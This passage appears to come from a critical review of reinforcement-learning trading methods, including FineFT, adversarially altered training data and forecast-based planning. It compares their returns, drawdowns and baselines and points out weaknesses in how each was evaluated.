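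If the imitation penalty is too small, all the policies may converge on the same strategy, and if it is too large, they just copy their experts. The policy that chooses among the others can react quickly to changes that show in its inputs, much as DeepTrader's market unit can, but it can learn only from the crashes in its price history.

### Recognising unfamiliar states

*FineFT* (2025) adds a check on whether the current market resembles anything its agents have seen. It trades cryptocurrency futures with fivefold leverage, so a 10% move against a position loses half the money behind it. The paper motivates the check with late 2022, when US interest rates were rising sharply. It reduces about 300 indicators to one number with t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together, and a cluster near −20 suddenly jumps to 20. Distances between t-SNE clusters mean little, so the jump shows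 that the market state changed but not by how much.

The method works in three stages:

1. Several deep Q-networks first train on the same example trades, including trades that would have been best in hindsight. After that, each new experience updates mainly the network that predicted it best, along with a few neighbours, so different networks come to specialise in different kinds of market.
2. The developers divide the validation period into types of market by the slope of the price and keep the most profitable network for each type. For each type they also train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a state into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar states badly.
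3. During trading, each autoencoder scores the latest states by the share of its reference states that it fits even worse. If the best smoothed score is above a threshold, the matching Q-network trades. Otherwise a cautious rule takes over, which opens no new positions and closes an existing one once it has lost more than 5%.

The test covered four coins at five-minute intervals over the second half of 2023, with a fee of 0.02%. The table compares FineFT with whichever of the 12 competing methods earned the most on each coin.

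| Coin | FineFT, return | FineFT, maximum drawdown | Best competitor, return | Best competitor, maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

FineFT earned the most only on Bitcoin, although the FineFT paper reports that it led on two coins. Its cautious rule is meant to limit drawdowns, which were much smaller than those of the most profitable competitors. That rule controlled trading for most of the test, and increasingly so as time passed since training.

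The main comparison does not include a buy-and-hold portfolio. Holding Bitcoin without leverage would have returned nearly 40% over those six months, so part of the 76.9% may come from holding a rising coin with borrowed money. The competitors also used FineFT's values for any hyperparameters they had in common with it, and some may never have learned to trade. Three of them returned exactly −64.79% on BNB, which suggests they held the same fixed position throughout.

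The developers tuned the threshold on the same six months of data that they used to train the autoencoders. The tuning therefore used only familiar states and gives little evidence of where the threshold should be for new ones. The late-2022 jump fell within the training year, so the test does not show how FineFT would have handled it. The autoencoders also process only the inputs, so they would not have detected the change that ruined the momentum trader.

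### Cautious value estimates and adversarial training

Yuan and colleagues try to limit errors in value estimates for unseen states by simulating plausible market changes. They split the price record into 64-day stretches and alter them in three ways. The first turns the gains of each day's top 10% of stocks into losses. The second reverses the order of the days, which reverses the trend. The third keeps only every fourth day, which speeds up the changes.

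Training has two levels. A copy of the agent first learns from one stretch of market data, and the method then scores that copy on other stretches, some of them altered. It adjusts the original agent's weights to improve those scores, which favours learning that carries over from one market to another.

The critic's training target also becomes more pessimistic. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, it is

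$$\min_{n=0,\dots,3}\left[\,r^{(n)} + \gamma\,Q\!\left(s'^{(n)}, a'^{(n)}\right)\right]$$

where *n* = 0 is the recorded next day and the other three are its altered versions. Suppose a position is worth +3% on the recorded day and −2%, +1% and +4% in the altered versions. The critic then learns −2%. The paired critics of TD3 and SAC are less of a safeguard, because both learn from the same prices and can share the same mistake.

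A final round of training uses only real prices from the most recent year. Adding altered data to that round as well cut the return on Chinese stocks from 184% to 84%.

With ten seeds, the fixed agent's Sharpe ratio was 1.35 on Chinese stocks, against 0.23 for the index, and 1.11 on US stocks, against 0.98. A ratio estimated from three years has an error of nearly 0.6, so the lead on US stocks means little. The agent's pessimism did not clearly limit losses, as its drawdown was 28% in China, against 31% for the index, and 31% in the US, against 28%.

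The altered data account for only part of the gain. With yearly updates but without the altered data, the agent returned 166% on Chinese stocks, already more than StockFormer's 146%. The choice of stocks probably helped all the agents, because the 88 Chinese stocks come from StockFormer's dataset, which includes only stocks with nearly complete price records. The comparison includes the index but no equal-weight portfolio of the same 88 stocks. On a broader list of 587 stocks, the agent returned 52% against 15% for the market, a much smaller lead than on the 88.

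Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, trained agents to avoid variable returns while an adversary interfered with their learning. The aim was a policy that does well even under the worst interference, and the researchers tested this in a simulated market. Such training prepares an agent only for the kinds of disruption its adversary can cause. A stronger adversary covers more cases, but it may also teach the agent that not trading is the safest policy.

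### Planning before each trade

The main proposal in *Plan Before You Trade* is to adjust the policy every day. A separately trained forecaster predicts prices for the next 50 trading days, and the method creates 512 variations on the forecast, based on the forecaster's past errors. Since it assumes that the agent's trades don't move prices, it can calculate exactly what the policy would earn in each variation, fees included. It then changes the policy's weights in two small steps to increase

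$$\bar{J} - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left(J_k - \bar{J},\,0\right)^2}$$

where *J*ₖ is the result in variation *k*, J̄ is the average over all *K* variations, and λ sets how heavily below-average results count. The agent makes one day's trade, keeps its new weights and repeats the process the next day.

This raised the return in 28 of 30 combinations of algorithm, market and year. The table shows results for the Dow stocks after costs, averaged over the five algorithms.

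| Test year | Buy-and-hold, return | Agents without planning, return | Agents with planning, return | Buy-and-hold, Sharpe ratio | Agents with planning, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15.6% | 12.6% | 41.4% | 1.33 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 12.6% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2025 | 15.9% | 15.3% | 23.1% | 1.01 | 1.08 |

The agents with planning beat buy-and-hold on average in every year, which few methods in this field have managed after costs. But almost all of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio comes from 2023. In the other two years, the higher returns came with a roughly proportional increase in risk, and drawdowns grew in 12 of the 15 stock combinations. Stocks rose in all three years, but the currency test includes 2024, when buy-and-hold lost 5.9% and the agents with planning lost between 3.2% and 5.5%.

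The result depends on the forecaster, which explained only 1.6% of the variation in daily stock price moves. To test this dependence, the researchers built artificial forecasts of known quality by mixing in real future prices. With forecasts that explained 5% of the variation, every agent's Sharpe ratio improved in every year. With forecasts that explained 0.5%, planning lowered TD3's Sharpe ratio on 2024 stocks from 1.01 to 0.69.

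A standard optimizer given the same real forecasts earned 9.0% a year when it planned one day ahead and 6.3% when it planned 50 days ahead, both well below buy-and-hold. This is plausibly because the trained agents start from a broad portfolio and move away from it in small steps, whereas the optimizer acts on the forecast at once. An agent takes about 500 of these steps over a year, so by the end of the year its policy may be far from the one the researchers validated.

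### Comparisons, costs and added settings

Only *Plan Before You Trade* compares its agents, after costs, with a passive portfolio of the same assets. The last column of the table shows the number of main settings each method adds to an ordinary agent.

| Study | Passive comparison | Trading costs | Test period | Added settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and colleagues | none | none | 2012–2021 | 3 |
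| Liu and Yang | long–short portfolios only | none mentioned | 2000–2020 | 4 |
| *FineFT* | none in the main results | 0.02% | July–December 2023 | at least 9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | index | included | April 2019–April 2022 | about 7 |
| *Plan Before You Trade* | buy-and-hold and equal-weight | 0.1% | 2023–2025 | 6, plus the forecaster's own |

Researchers fix most of these settings by judgement. FineFT tuned three of the settings for switching between policies, on one six-month validation period. For the planning method, only λ was tuned, from three values on each validation year. In tests of this method, larger daily steps helped when the forecast was good and hurt when it was weak, so no single step size was best in every market and year.
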